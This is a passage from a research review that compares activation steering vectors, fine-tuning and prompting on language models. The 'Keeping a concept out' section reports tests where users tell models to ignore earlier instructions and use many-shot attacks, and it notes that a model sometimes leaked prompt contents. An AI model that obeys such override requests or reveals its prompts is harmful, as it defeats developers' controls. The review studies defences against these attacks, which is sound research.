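In SteerScope, neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning beat prompting on all three ratings. On the 9B model, LoRA did worse than prompting on all three. On the 2B model, it expressed the concept slightly more than prompting did but lost nearly three times as much relevance. Full fine-tuning followed the same pattern but lost more relevance on both models.

The results for full fine-tuning are weak evidence because Yang and colleagues applied it to only 20 concepts to save computation, and the English test uses only the text concepts among those 20.

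PSR does better against LoRA than against prompting. On the 9B model, PSR increased concept expression by 1.410 points, compared with 0.819 for LoRA, with almost the same losses of relevance and fluency. On the 2B model, PSR increased concept expression more than LoRA did but also lost more relevance.

However, PSR ran at the best of 14 strengths, while LoRA ran at one fixed setting. LoRA's update can also be scaled, as in the RePS experiments, so a fairer test would measure LoRA at several strengths too. Training LoRA with a preference loss might also have given it a better balance between steering and side effects.

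### Trained edits against optimisation-free ones

Within activation steering, trained edits generally had a better trade-off than optimisation-free ones. The methods with the best scores often act at several layers, so their advantage may not come from training alone. The RePS vector and the difference of means are easier to compare because both add a fixed vector at layer 20. On each model, the RePS vector increased concept expression about three times as much as the difference of means did, and reduced relevance about 1.8 times as much. It reduced fluency less on the 2B model and by about the same amount on the 9B model.

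Yang and colleagues suggest that feedback during training may explain the difference. But training doesn't always produce better results. On the 9B model, the supervised steering vector did worse than the difference of means on both concept expression, where it gained only 0.193 points, and relevance, where it lost 0.698 points.

For most methods with an adjustable strength, side effects grew as concept expression rose. But on the 2B model, some vectors at low strength raised accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test above its unsteered level. Reversing these vectors removed the gains or turned them into losses, so a small disturbance alone does not explain them. The effect seems to depend on how the concept's direction overlaps with the abilities the test requires.

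### Does the result depend on the weights?

The composite gives each metric a weight of 1/11, which implies that a loss of fluency matters as much as an equal increase in harmful answers. To test other priorities, Yang and colleagues drew a million sets of weights from each of three Dirichlet distributions. These distributions produce non-negative weights that add up to one. With parameter $a$, each of the eleven weights has an average of 1/11 and a standard deviation of

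$$\sqrt{\frac{10}{121\,(11a + 1)}}.$$

A large $a$ keeps the weights nearly equal, and a small $a$ puts most of the weight on a few metrics. The last two columns give the share of draws in which no other method, at any tested strength, dominated prompting.

| Weights | Standard deviation of each weight | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal, $a = 5$ | 0.04 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
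| All combinations equally likely, $a = 1$ | 0.08 | 99.83% | 99.92% |
| Concentrated on a few metrics, $a = 0.2$ | 0.16 | 88.61% | 92.07% |

So equal weighting does not explain prompting's position. But with concentrated weights, some other method dominated prompting in 8% to 11% of draws.

The methods' ranking also depended on the metric, especially on the 2B model. The ranking by false refusals correlated weakly or negatively with most of the other rankings, so a method that preserves knowledge and fluency may still make the model refuse harmless requests.

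The test reuses the same measurements in every draw, so it doesn't account for errors in them or for harms that SteerScope leaves out. It also checks only whether another method dominates prompting, so a result near 100% doesn't mean that prompting is much better than the other methods.

### Safety behaviour that nobody meant to change

SteerScope covers bias, truthfulness and harmful requests, but not flattery or political opinions. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) examined a wider range of safety behaviour, using 18 datasets grouped into nine areas. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B towards five goals: fewer refusals, less of two kinds of hallucination, and less of two kinds of social bias. After each intervention, they also tested the other areas.

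The comparison covered five methods, none of which trains on the steered model's output. Two remove a difference-of-means direction, and one of these also adds an offset to keep the activation near its normal value. The other three each add a direction, computed by difference of means, PCA or LAT.

If $y_d$ is the unsteered score on dataset $d$ and $y_d'$ the steered one, success on the target datasets $T$ is

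$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{d \in T}\frac{y_d' - y_d}{1 - y_d}.$$

Raising a score from 0.80 to 0.90 closes half of the remaining gap, so its effectiveness is 0.5. For the datasets $O$ in all other areas, the benchmark measures

$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{d \in O}(y_d' - y_d)^2}.$$

Squaring the changes means that improvements also count as unintended changes. If four other scores change by 0, −0.02, +0.20 and −0.04, entanglement is 0.10, even though the average score rises by 0.035. Entanglement measures the size of these changes regardless of direction, whereas SteerScope's composite would treat them as a net improvement.

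Removing a difference-of-means direction, with or without the offset, was the most effective way to reduce refusals and bias. Attempts to reduce hallucinations had less consistent results. All five methods also changed behaviour they did not target:

- Social behaviour, which covers flattery, brand preference, human-like self-description and prolonging conversations, worsened by up to 76%.
- Reducing refusals lowered scores on everyday moral judgments by up to 26%.
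- Reducing hallucinations shifted political answers in different directions, from 25% to the right to 28% to the left. The conference abstract of *SteeringSafety* gives smaller shifts of 21% and 19%.

These figures are the extremes from 75 combinations of goal, method and model, so they don't describe a typical vector. Some unintended changes were improvements. Removing the refusal direction made Llama and Qwen less likely to alter a user's opinion when asked to rephrase it. Reasoning ability changed little.

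The researchers limited side effects by discarding any combination of layer and strength that shifted next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. They also tried a gate that applies the edit only when a prompt's activation resembles those of the targeted prompts. For refusals, the gated edit was as effective as the unfiltered one, with entanglement close to that of the filtered edit. The gate worked poorly for bias, probably because questions about bias resemble the ordinary prompts used to set its threshold.

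Siu and colleagues didn't test prompting or fine-tuning on the same goals, so we can't tell from their results whether a prompt with the same aim would change other behaviours less. The results are still a reason to test an honesty or bias vector on many other behaviours before using it. They may overstate the side effects of trained vectors, since SteerScope found better trade-offs for those.

### Is adjustable strength an advantage?

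A developer can make a steering vector weaker or stronger without rewriting or retraining anything. A prompt has no such strength setting, and Yang and colleagues argue that activation steering remains useful because a model steered at higher strengths can express a concept more strongly.

The prompt in the second row of the earlier table weakens this argument for the 9B model. It is a fixed sentence telling the model to include content related to the concept, even if the answer makes no sense. It raised concept expression by 1.453 points, more than PSR did at its chosen strength. It also lowered relevance by 0.514 points, so PSR balanced the two better, but changing a prompt's wording can move a model along the same trade-off. On the 2B model, the prompt raised concept expression by only 0.765 points, compared with 1.312 for PSR. Adjusting a vector's strength is therefore most useful when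 a model follows instructions poorly or when a developer needs finer control than wording allows.

### Keeping a concept out

The case for activation steering is stronger when the goal is to suppress a concept. Wu and colleagues applied their trained vectors with negative strengths and compared this with a prompt, written by GPT-4o-mini, that told the model to avoid the concept.

The first of two tests used AxBench concepts, with instructions rewritten to elicit the concept. The score works like AxBench's overall score, except that $2 - C$ replaces the concept rating $C$, so a high score means the answer is fluent, relevant and avoids the concept.

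The second test used 20 rules about form that a program could check, similar to those in IFEval. Here, users also asked the model to ignore its earlier instructions. The researchers put the defensive prompt either before or after the user's request.

| Test and defence | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No request to ignore instructions** | | | | |
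| Prompt | 1.447 | 1.431 | 1.297 | 1.258 |
| Vector, language modelling | 1.154 | 0.862 | 0.912 | 0.940 |
| Vector, RePS | 1.100 | 0.834 | 1.035 | 1.031 |
| **Request to ignore instructions** | | | | |
| Prompt before the request | 0.561 | 0.561 | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| Prompt after the request | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| Vector, language modelling | 0.873 | 0.542 | 0.728 | 0.700 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.952 | 0.518 | 0.870 | 0.734 |

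In the first test, prompting beat both vectors on every model. On Gemma-3-27B, prompting scored 1.258 and the RePS vector scored 1.031. In the second test, the RePS vector scored 0.734 on the same model, while the prompt scored 0.275 when placed before the request and 0.135 when placed after it.

The two tests use different concepts and score them differently, so the fall from 1.258 to 0.275 doesn't measure how much the requests weakened the prompt. The order of the methods within each test is better evidence. Wu and colleagues conclude that vectors were more robust on all the models, but at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, both vectors scored slightly below the prompt placed before the request.

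The prompt scored lower on the larger Gemma-3 model than on the smaller one. Wu and colleagues attribute this to larger models following instructions better, including instructions to ignore earlier ones. A vector doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. In the attention formula given earlier, a user's request can reduce the share of attention $\lambda_i$ that tokens give to the defensive prompt, but it can't change a strength $\alpha$ that the developer has fixed. This fits Bao and colleagues' finding that models steered with vectors on every token kept expressing a concept that users had forbidden.

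Wu and colleagues also tested Gemma-3-12B against many-shot attacks, which use a long series of example answers that break the rule. The RePS vector did much better than a prompt placed before these examples, but only about as well as one placed after them. However, the model sometimes revealed the contents of prompts placed after the request.

A vector can be a useful defence when users have a reason to override the developer's instructions. It still fails often, scoring 0.734 out of 2, and the test covers only 20 rules. The test also doesn't measure how suppression affects knowledge, arithmetic or other safety behaviour.

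### Is steering cheaper to run?

Papers often describe steering vectors as needing few resources. Stanford NLP's *On representation steering* (2025), a blog post by AxBench's lead author Zhengxuan Wu, compares the resources that steering vectors and other methods need, and finds that prompting needs few too.

A steering prompt takes memory because the model stores vectors, called keys and values, for every token it has read. If the prompt has $x$ tokens and the whole context has $C$, the prompt takes up $x/C$ of this store. The prompt also adds computation because each new token must attend to it. The post gives this added share as

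$$\frac{x\,(2d_k + d_v)}{C\,(2d_k + d_v) + 4H^2},$$

where $H$ is the model's width, and $d_k$ and $d_v$ are the sizes of a key and a value. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the post uses $H = 4096$ and $d_k = d_v = 64$.

The table applies the post's formulas to a context of 4,096 tokens. LoRA and ReFT have rank 8 and act at one layer. Memory is relative to the stored keys and values.

| Method | Extra memory | Computation per new token, as printed | Computation per new token, recalculated |
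|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt of 50 tokens | 1.2% | 0.03% | 0.014% |
| Prompt of 400 tokens | 9.8% | 0.24% | 0.113% |
| Steering vector | 0.02% | 0.00019% | 0.00019% |
| LoRA | 0.39% | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| ReFT on prompt tokens | 0.39% | 0% | 0% |

The figures for vectors and LoRA follow from the formulas, but those for prompts don't. The post's figure for a 400-token prompt falls from 1.56% at 512 tokens of context to 0.06% at 16,384, but the formula gives about 0.11% at both lengths because $4H^2$ is much larger than the rest of the denominator. Elsewhere, the post gives 0.0001% and 0.001% for prompts of 50 and 400 tokens at 16,384 tokens of context. These are roughly the correct fractions with a percent sign added, so the percentages should be 100 times as large.

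The post also understates how much memory prompts use. It puts the memory use of prompts of up to 400 tokens below 1% once the context exceeds 16,000 tokens, but 400 tokens is 2.4% of 16,384.

The formula leaves out the feed-forward layers, which do most of the computation. It also counts only 64 numbers for a token's keys in each layer and 64 for its values, while Llama-2-7B stores 4,096 of each. With both corrections, a 400-token prompt adds about 1.4% to the computation for each new token at a context of 4,096. That is still small, but tens of thousands of times the computation needed to add one vector. At 16-bit precision, the prompt's keys and values take up about 210 megabytes, compared with 8 kilobytes for a vector.

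For short conversations, the larger overhead may be the initial processing of the prompt, which Stanford NLP's post omits. If a user asks a 20-token question and gets a 128-token answer, adding a 400-token steering prompt raises the number of tokens to process from 148 to 548. A server can avoid most of this extra processing by storing the prompt's keys and values once and reusing them for every conversation that begins with that prompt.

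Vectors therefore use fewer computing resources than prompts, but the saving matters mainly for long steering prompts, short contexts or servers with little spare memory. Other edits don't always have this advantage. Wu and colleagues note that merging LoRA into the weights removes its extra computation but is impractical for a server that switches between many adapters. FLAS also slows generation.

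Prompting takes less preparation. Training a RePS vector requires example responses and a separate run for each concept, whereas one request to a language model is enough to produce a steering prompt. Using a vector also requires access to the model's activations, which customers of commercial chat services usually don't have.

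## Do the findings hold for other models, tasks and languages?

Most of the rankings so far come from two Gemma-2 models and one task, adding a concept to an answer. Other studies change the language, the kind of target, the wording of the prompt or the model. Several leave out prompting or trained edits, so each of those can confirm only part of the rankings.

### The same edits in four other languages

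Yang and colleagues chose each method's steering strength using English instructions, then tested the steered models on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They compared each result with the unsteered model's result in the same language, so a steering method isn't marked down because the model is weaker in, for example, Korean.

The table covers 50 text concepts on Gemma-2-2B. Retention is the share of the English gain in overall score that remains in the other four languages. The other columns give changes in the judge's ratings, first in English and then in the other languages.

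| Method | Retention | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a model | 100% | 0.96, 1.03 | 0.11, 0.20 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| LoRA | 92% | 1.08, 1.12 | 0.30, 0.47 | 0.03, 0.06 |
| PSR, all layers | 92% | 1.31, 1.34 | 0.48, 0.58 | 0.07, 0.05 |
| LoReFT | 79% | 1.21, 1.09 | 0.42, 0.57 | 0.04, 0.10 |
| HyperSteer | 57% | 0.79, 0.80 | 0.34, 0.72 | 0.16, 0.45 |
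| RePS vector | 57% | 0.92, 0.89 | 0.48, 0.82 | 0.17, 0.43 |
| Difference of means | 46% | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.27, 0.61 | 0.26, 0.58 |
| FLAS | 43% | 1.06, 0.47 | 0.67, 0.57 | 0.15, 0.28 |

Most methods still steer the model toward the concept when the language changes, but the answers get worse. For example, a model steered to talk about the bridge would still mention it when asked in Korean for a bread recipe, but would more often write clumsy text or leave out the recipe. FLAS is the exception, because its effect on the concept fell by more than half.

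Which method works best in the other languages depends on its English gain as well as its retention. Multiplying the two gives about 0.87 for PSR at all layers, 0.85 for prompting, 0.74 for LoRA, 0.69 for LoReFT, 0.36 for the RePS vector, 0.26 for FLAS and 0.10 for the difference of means. PSR and prompting stay close, while single-layer vectors fall further behind. The RePS vector had 75% of prompting's gain in English but only 43% in the other languages.

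The test doesn't show why the quality drops. A steering strength that suits English may be too high for Korean, and searching for the best strength separately in each language would reveal this. A vector learned from English examples may also push the model towards English text. On the 9B model, too, activation methods tended to retain less than prompting, with large differences between methods.

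### From a broad trait to an exact word

Many of AxBench's concepts are narrow. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces SteerEval, a benchmark of behaviour that a developer might ask for. It has 72 targets on personality, sentiment and language features, at three levels of detail. In one example, the broad target is to express autonomy, the middle one is to express it through self-directed choice, and the narrow one is to use the word "self-authored".

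A language model wrote the examples, and annotators checked them. Each target has 70 contrastive training pairs, and the two answers in each pair differ in as few words as possible. The researchers used five separate questions to choose each vector's strength and 30 more to test the vector. GPT-4.1-mini, another OpenAI model, rated concept, instruction and fluency from 0 to 4, and the score is again the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

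The next table averages the scores over the three areas. Each cell gives the scores for Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, in that order. These averages come from the paper's detailed results and differ slightly from those quoted in its text.

| Method | Broad trait | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19, 0.83, 0.94 | 1.18, 0.92, 0.96 | 0.07, 0.06, 0.07 |
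| Prompt without examples | 2.96, 2.75, 2.85 | 3.21, 2.84, 3.12 | 3.12, 3.11, 2.72 |
| Prompt with three example pairs | 3.02, 3.08, 3.33 | 3.22, 3.36, 3.50 | 3.12, 3.27, 3.21 |
| RePS vector | 3.02, 2.79, 2.87 | 2.72, 2.74, 2.78 | 1.92, 1.01, 1.00 |
| Difference of means | 3.00, 2.69, 2.68 | 2.85, 2.70, 2.83 | 0.09, 0.14, 0.16 |
| PCA | 1.78, 1.68, 1.57 | 1.49, 1.37, 1.62 | 0.07, 0.06, 0.13 |

When scores are averaged over all levels, every model gives the same order, with prompting first, then RePS, the difference of means and PCA. The AxBench comparisons found the same order on Gemma-2-9B, but these results come from different concepts, a different judge and two other model families. They therefore confirm the AxBench order independently, which SteerScope could not do.

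The gaps between methods depend heavily on the trait or concept being steered. For broad traits, the prompt without examples, the RePS vector and the difference of means score within 0.2 points of each other on each model. On AxBench's concepts, prompting scored more than three times as high as the difference of means. The difference of means therefore did poorly on AxBench partly because of the concepts tested. Cleaner training pairs may also have helped it on the broad traits.

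For exact wording, the difference of means scores hardly better than no steering. One possible reason is that if the average runs over every token of an answer, a pair that differs in one word contributes very little to the vector. A fixed vector also pushes at every token, although the model needs to write the word only once or twice. A prompt avoids both problems because it can contain the word. Xu and colleagues found that with stronger vectors, the concept rating often stayed low even after the answers got worse.

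RePS beat the difference of means by 0.85 to 1.8 points on exact wording, but by at most about 0.2 on broad traits. On manner of expression, it was slightly behind for two of the three models. So training on the output mattered most when the target was a particular piece of text. SteerEval doesn't include PSR or any other gated edit. Such edits might do better on exact wording because their strength can rise at a single token.

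### Writing styles, new tasks and several vectors at once

Style is a more practical target than most of AxBench's concepts, and users often want several styles together. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, 2026) tested 36 vectors for writing preferences on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They computed each vector as a difference of means from the model's own answers to everyday questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee. They then searched for the layer and strength that best expressed the style while keeping coherence at or above 75 out of 100.

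The vectors for bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal and informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis were among the ten most effective on both models. Those for rhyme, screenplay format, conditional sentences and the third person were among the ten least effective. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for styles that the models already tend to use and that shape a whole answer. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, so the difficulty of steering it fits the SteerEval results. The explanation is less convincing for capitals, which also affect only a few words but were easy to steer.

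They next used the same vectors for writing summaries and emails. Many styles became weaker, especially in summaries. Header structure and second-person narration transferred badly on both models, but tweet style became stronger. Some of these changes may come from the scoring rather than the new task, because GPT-4.1-mini rated the everyday answers from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o rated the summaries and emails from −2 to 2.

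Combining two vectors lowered the average expression of each style by 20 to 40 points on Qwen and 16 to 26 on Llama, depending on how the researchers combined them. When they kept each vector's own strength, coherence fell to between 37 and 65. Scaling the vectors to length one and averaging them kept coherence above 75:

$$\Phi(h) = h + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{v_j}{\|v_j\|}.$$

This formula itself causes some loss of expression. If the $n$ directions are at right angles to each other, each style gets a push of $\alpha/n$ and the whole edit has length $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$, so going from one style to four at the same $\alpha$ cuts each push to a quarter and halves the length of the edit. This fits the results, in which coherence rose and expression fell as the researchers added vectors. They note that $\alpha$ probably needs to rise with the number of styles, so the drop doesn't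 measure how well four vectors could work at the best $\alpha$.

Since the study has no prompting baseline, it can't show whether a prompt that lists four preferences would do better.

### One strength under changing prompts

A deployed system usually keeps one steering strength while its prompts vary. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) imitates this by choosing one strength for each method on separate data and keeping it fixed. It compares four ways to find the vector to add: the difference of means, two versions of PCA, and inference-time intervention (ITI), which is based on linear probes. The models answer multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as refusal and hallucination.

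With ordinary prompts, the difference of means gave the target answer a higher probability than PCA did in all eight main comparisons, which cover two behaviours on each of four models (two Llama-2 models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-7B). For hallucination on Llama-2-7B, the difference of means raised the probability from 0.59 to 0.78, while PCA lowered it to 0.36. The two methods rank in the same order as in AxBench, which used newer models and a different task.

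A method then has to pass three tests, which the benchmark calls gates:

- *Controllability* requires a high enough score, a large enough improvement and stable results across questions.
- *Utility* limits the loss of accuracy on general knowledge and language tests.
- *Robustness* limits the drop in the target answer's probability when the prompt changes.

For refusal, Ding and colleagues applied the gates to the difference of means and ITI on the four models. All eight combinations of method and model failed the controllability gate, even though several had clear effects. On Llama-2-7B, for example, the difference of means raised the probability of the target answer from 0.65 to 0.77. The difference of means passed the utility gate on every model, while ITI failed it on all four. Only the difference of means on Gemma-7B passed the robustness gate.

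The robustness measure is hard to interpret, because it divides the steered model's result under a changed prompt by its result under the normal one:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{p_{\text{changed}}}{p_{\text{normal}}}.$$

If a new prompt removed the whole effect of steering on Llama-2-7B, the probability would fall from 0.77 back to 0.65, but retention would still be 84%. A prompt that changes the unsteered model's answers would also change retention, even if the vector raised the probability by as much as before.

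The same problem affects the most dramatic result, which came from encoding the questions in Base64, a format that turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The probability of the target answer ended between 0.46 and 0.51 in every main comparison, which is about chance for a question with two options. The models may have been unable to read the questions, in which case no vector could have helped.

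Changes that leave the text readable had mixed effects. A role instruction lowered the probability by 0.15 for ITI on hallucination with Llama-2-7B, but raised it by 0.13 for ITI on refusal with Llama-2-13B. A strength that works with one prompt therefore needs testing with the prompts a system will use. *FaithSteer-BENCH* doesn't compare vectors with prompting or with edits trained on outputs, so it can't show whether those methods are more robust.

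### Thirty-six models and three other methods

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, covered far more models, up to 36 from 14 families, with 1.5 to about 70 billion parameters. The methods were not the ones AxBench compares:

- **DoLa** aims to make answers more factual by changing how the model picks its next token. It converts the activations of an earlier layer into token probabilities and favours tokens whose probability has grown most by the last layer.
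- **Function vectors** come from prompts with ten worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital. The method averages the outputs of the most important attention heads, adds up these averages and adds the result to an activation in a prompt without examples.
- **Task vectors** replace an activation instead of adding to it. The replacement is the activation that the model computed for a prompt with five worked examples.

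If $q_L$ are the token probabilities at the last layer and $q_P$ those at the earlier one, DoLa scores each sufficiently probable token $t$ by

$$\log\frac{q_L(t)}{q_P(t)}.$$

The original results for DoLa covered only the first generation of Llama models. It raised the 7B model's accuracy on single-answer TruthfulQA questions from 26% to 32%. Of the other nine models that Da Silva and colleagues tested, only Pythia improved. Among the largest, Llama-3-70B stayed at 35%, Llama-2-70B fell from 37% to 34%, and Qwen2-72B fell from 44% to 39%.

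They also examined why the method failed. DoLa assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually across layers, but in the models they plotted, correct and incorrect answers became probable at the same layer. Comparing that layer with an earlier one therefore does little to distinguish them.

For the other two methods, the researchers compared each vector with a prompt containing five worked examples and measured how much of the prompt's accuracy the vector could recover. They tested 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses and translation.

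| Method | Recovers at least half | Recovers at least 90% | Recovers all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

Across many model families, a function vector did worse than prompting with five worked examples in 72% of all combinations of model and task, even with the best settings for each combination. But function vectors are only meant to reproduce the effect of examples, so they had little room to do better.

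With the search over layers, strengths and numbers of heads, the share that recovered at least 90% rose from 20% to 52%. A usable method can therefore appear to fail when its settings are copied from another model. Model size had no simple effect. Task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters, but DoLa didn't help the models with about 70 billion.

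### A commercial model

Kurzeja and Alex Turner, who led the work on activation addition, tested steering vectors on Google's Gemini 1.5. They trained the vectors with BiDPO, a preference-based method closely related to BiPO. On the first version of Flash and Pro, the vectors raised TruthfulQA scores by more than 10% and mostly preserved other abilities. On the second version, prompting became much stronger, the vectors didn't beat it, and the project ended.

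This result resembles the comparisons on Gemma, where prompting improved more than most activation methods as models got larger. It is weaker evidence than a benchmark because it covers one objective and one test, and the two researchers doubt that TruthfulQA measures truthfulness. But it shows that the vectors could lose their advantage when only the model changed.

Neither the Gemini work nor *Steering off Course* ranks the difference of means, RePS, LoRA and PSR against each other on very large models. The AxBench-style comparisons above go no larger than Qwen2.5-32B. They also use models that answer directly, rather than reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before answering. Bao and colleagues' arithmetic results suggest that editing every token could be especially harmful in reasoning models, but this is only a prediction.

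### What has support beyond Gemma?

Gemma-2-9B may be an unusual model to generalize from. When Da Silva and colleagues converted its early activations into token probabilities, one token already had a probability of nearly 1, unlike in the other models. They point out that Google trained Gemma-2-9B by distillation, in which a model learns to copy another model's predictions.

The next table sorts the main findings by whether they have support outside concept insertion on Gemma models.

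| Finding | Evidence elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Prompting beats a single added vector at adding a concept or trait | SteerEval on Qwen and Llama, and the second version of Gemini 1.5. For broad traits, the two are nearly tied on SteerEval, and on Qwen2.5-32B Bao and colleagues' prompt-only vector matched prompting |
| The difference of means beats PCA | SteerEval on Qwen and Llama, *FaithSteer-BENCH* on Llama-2 and Qwen, and Im and Li's multiple-choice tests on Llama-2 |
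| A RePS vector beats the difference of means | SteerEval on Qwen and Llama, mostly for exact wording. Cheng and colleagues found no clear advantage for a related loss on refusal |
| A preference loss beats language modelling | Concept insertion on Qwen2.5-32B, with Bao and colleagues' related loss |
| Editing a few prompt tokens beats editing every token | Concept insertion and arithmetic on Qwen2.5-32B |
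| A gate improves a single-layer vector | Heyman and Vandeputte's character traits on Llama and Qwen |
| PSR at all layers beats prompting on the AxBench score | None: Gemma-2 only |
| FLAS and HyperSteer beat single vectors trained for each concept | None: Gemma-2 only, and FLAS lost most of its gain in other languages |
| No activation method expresses concepts more strongly than prompting without more side effects overall | None: two Gemma-2 models |
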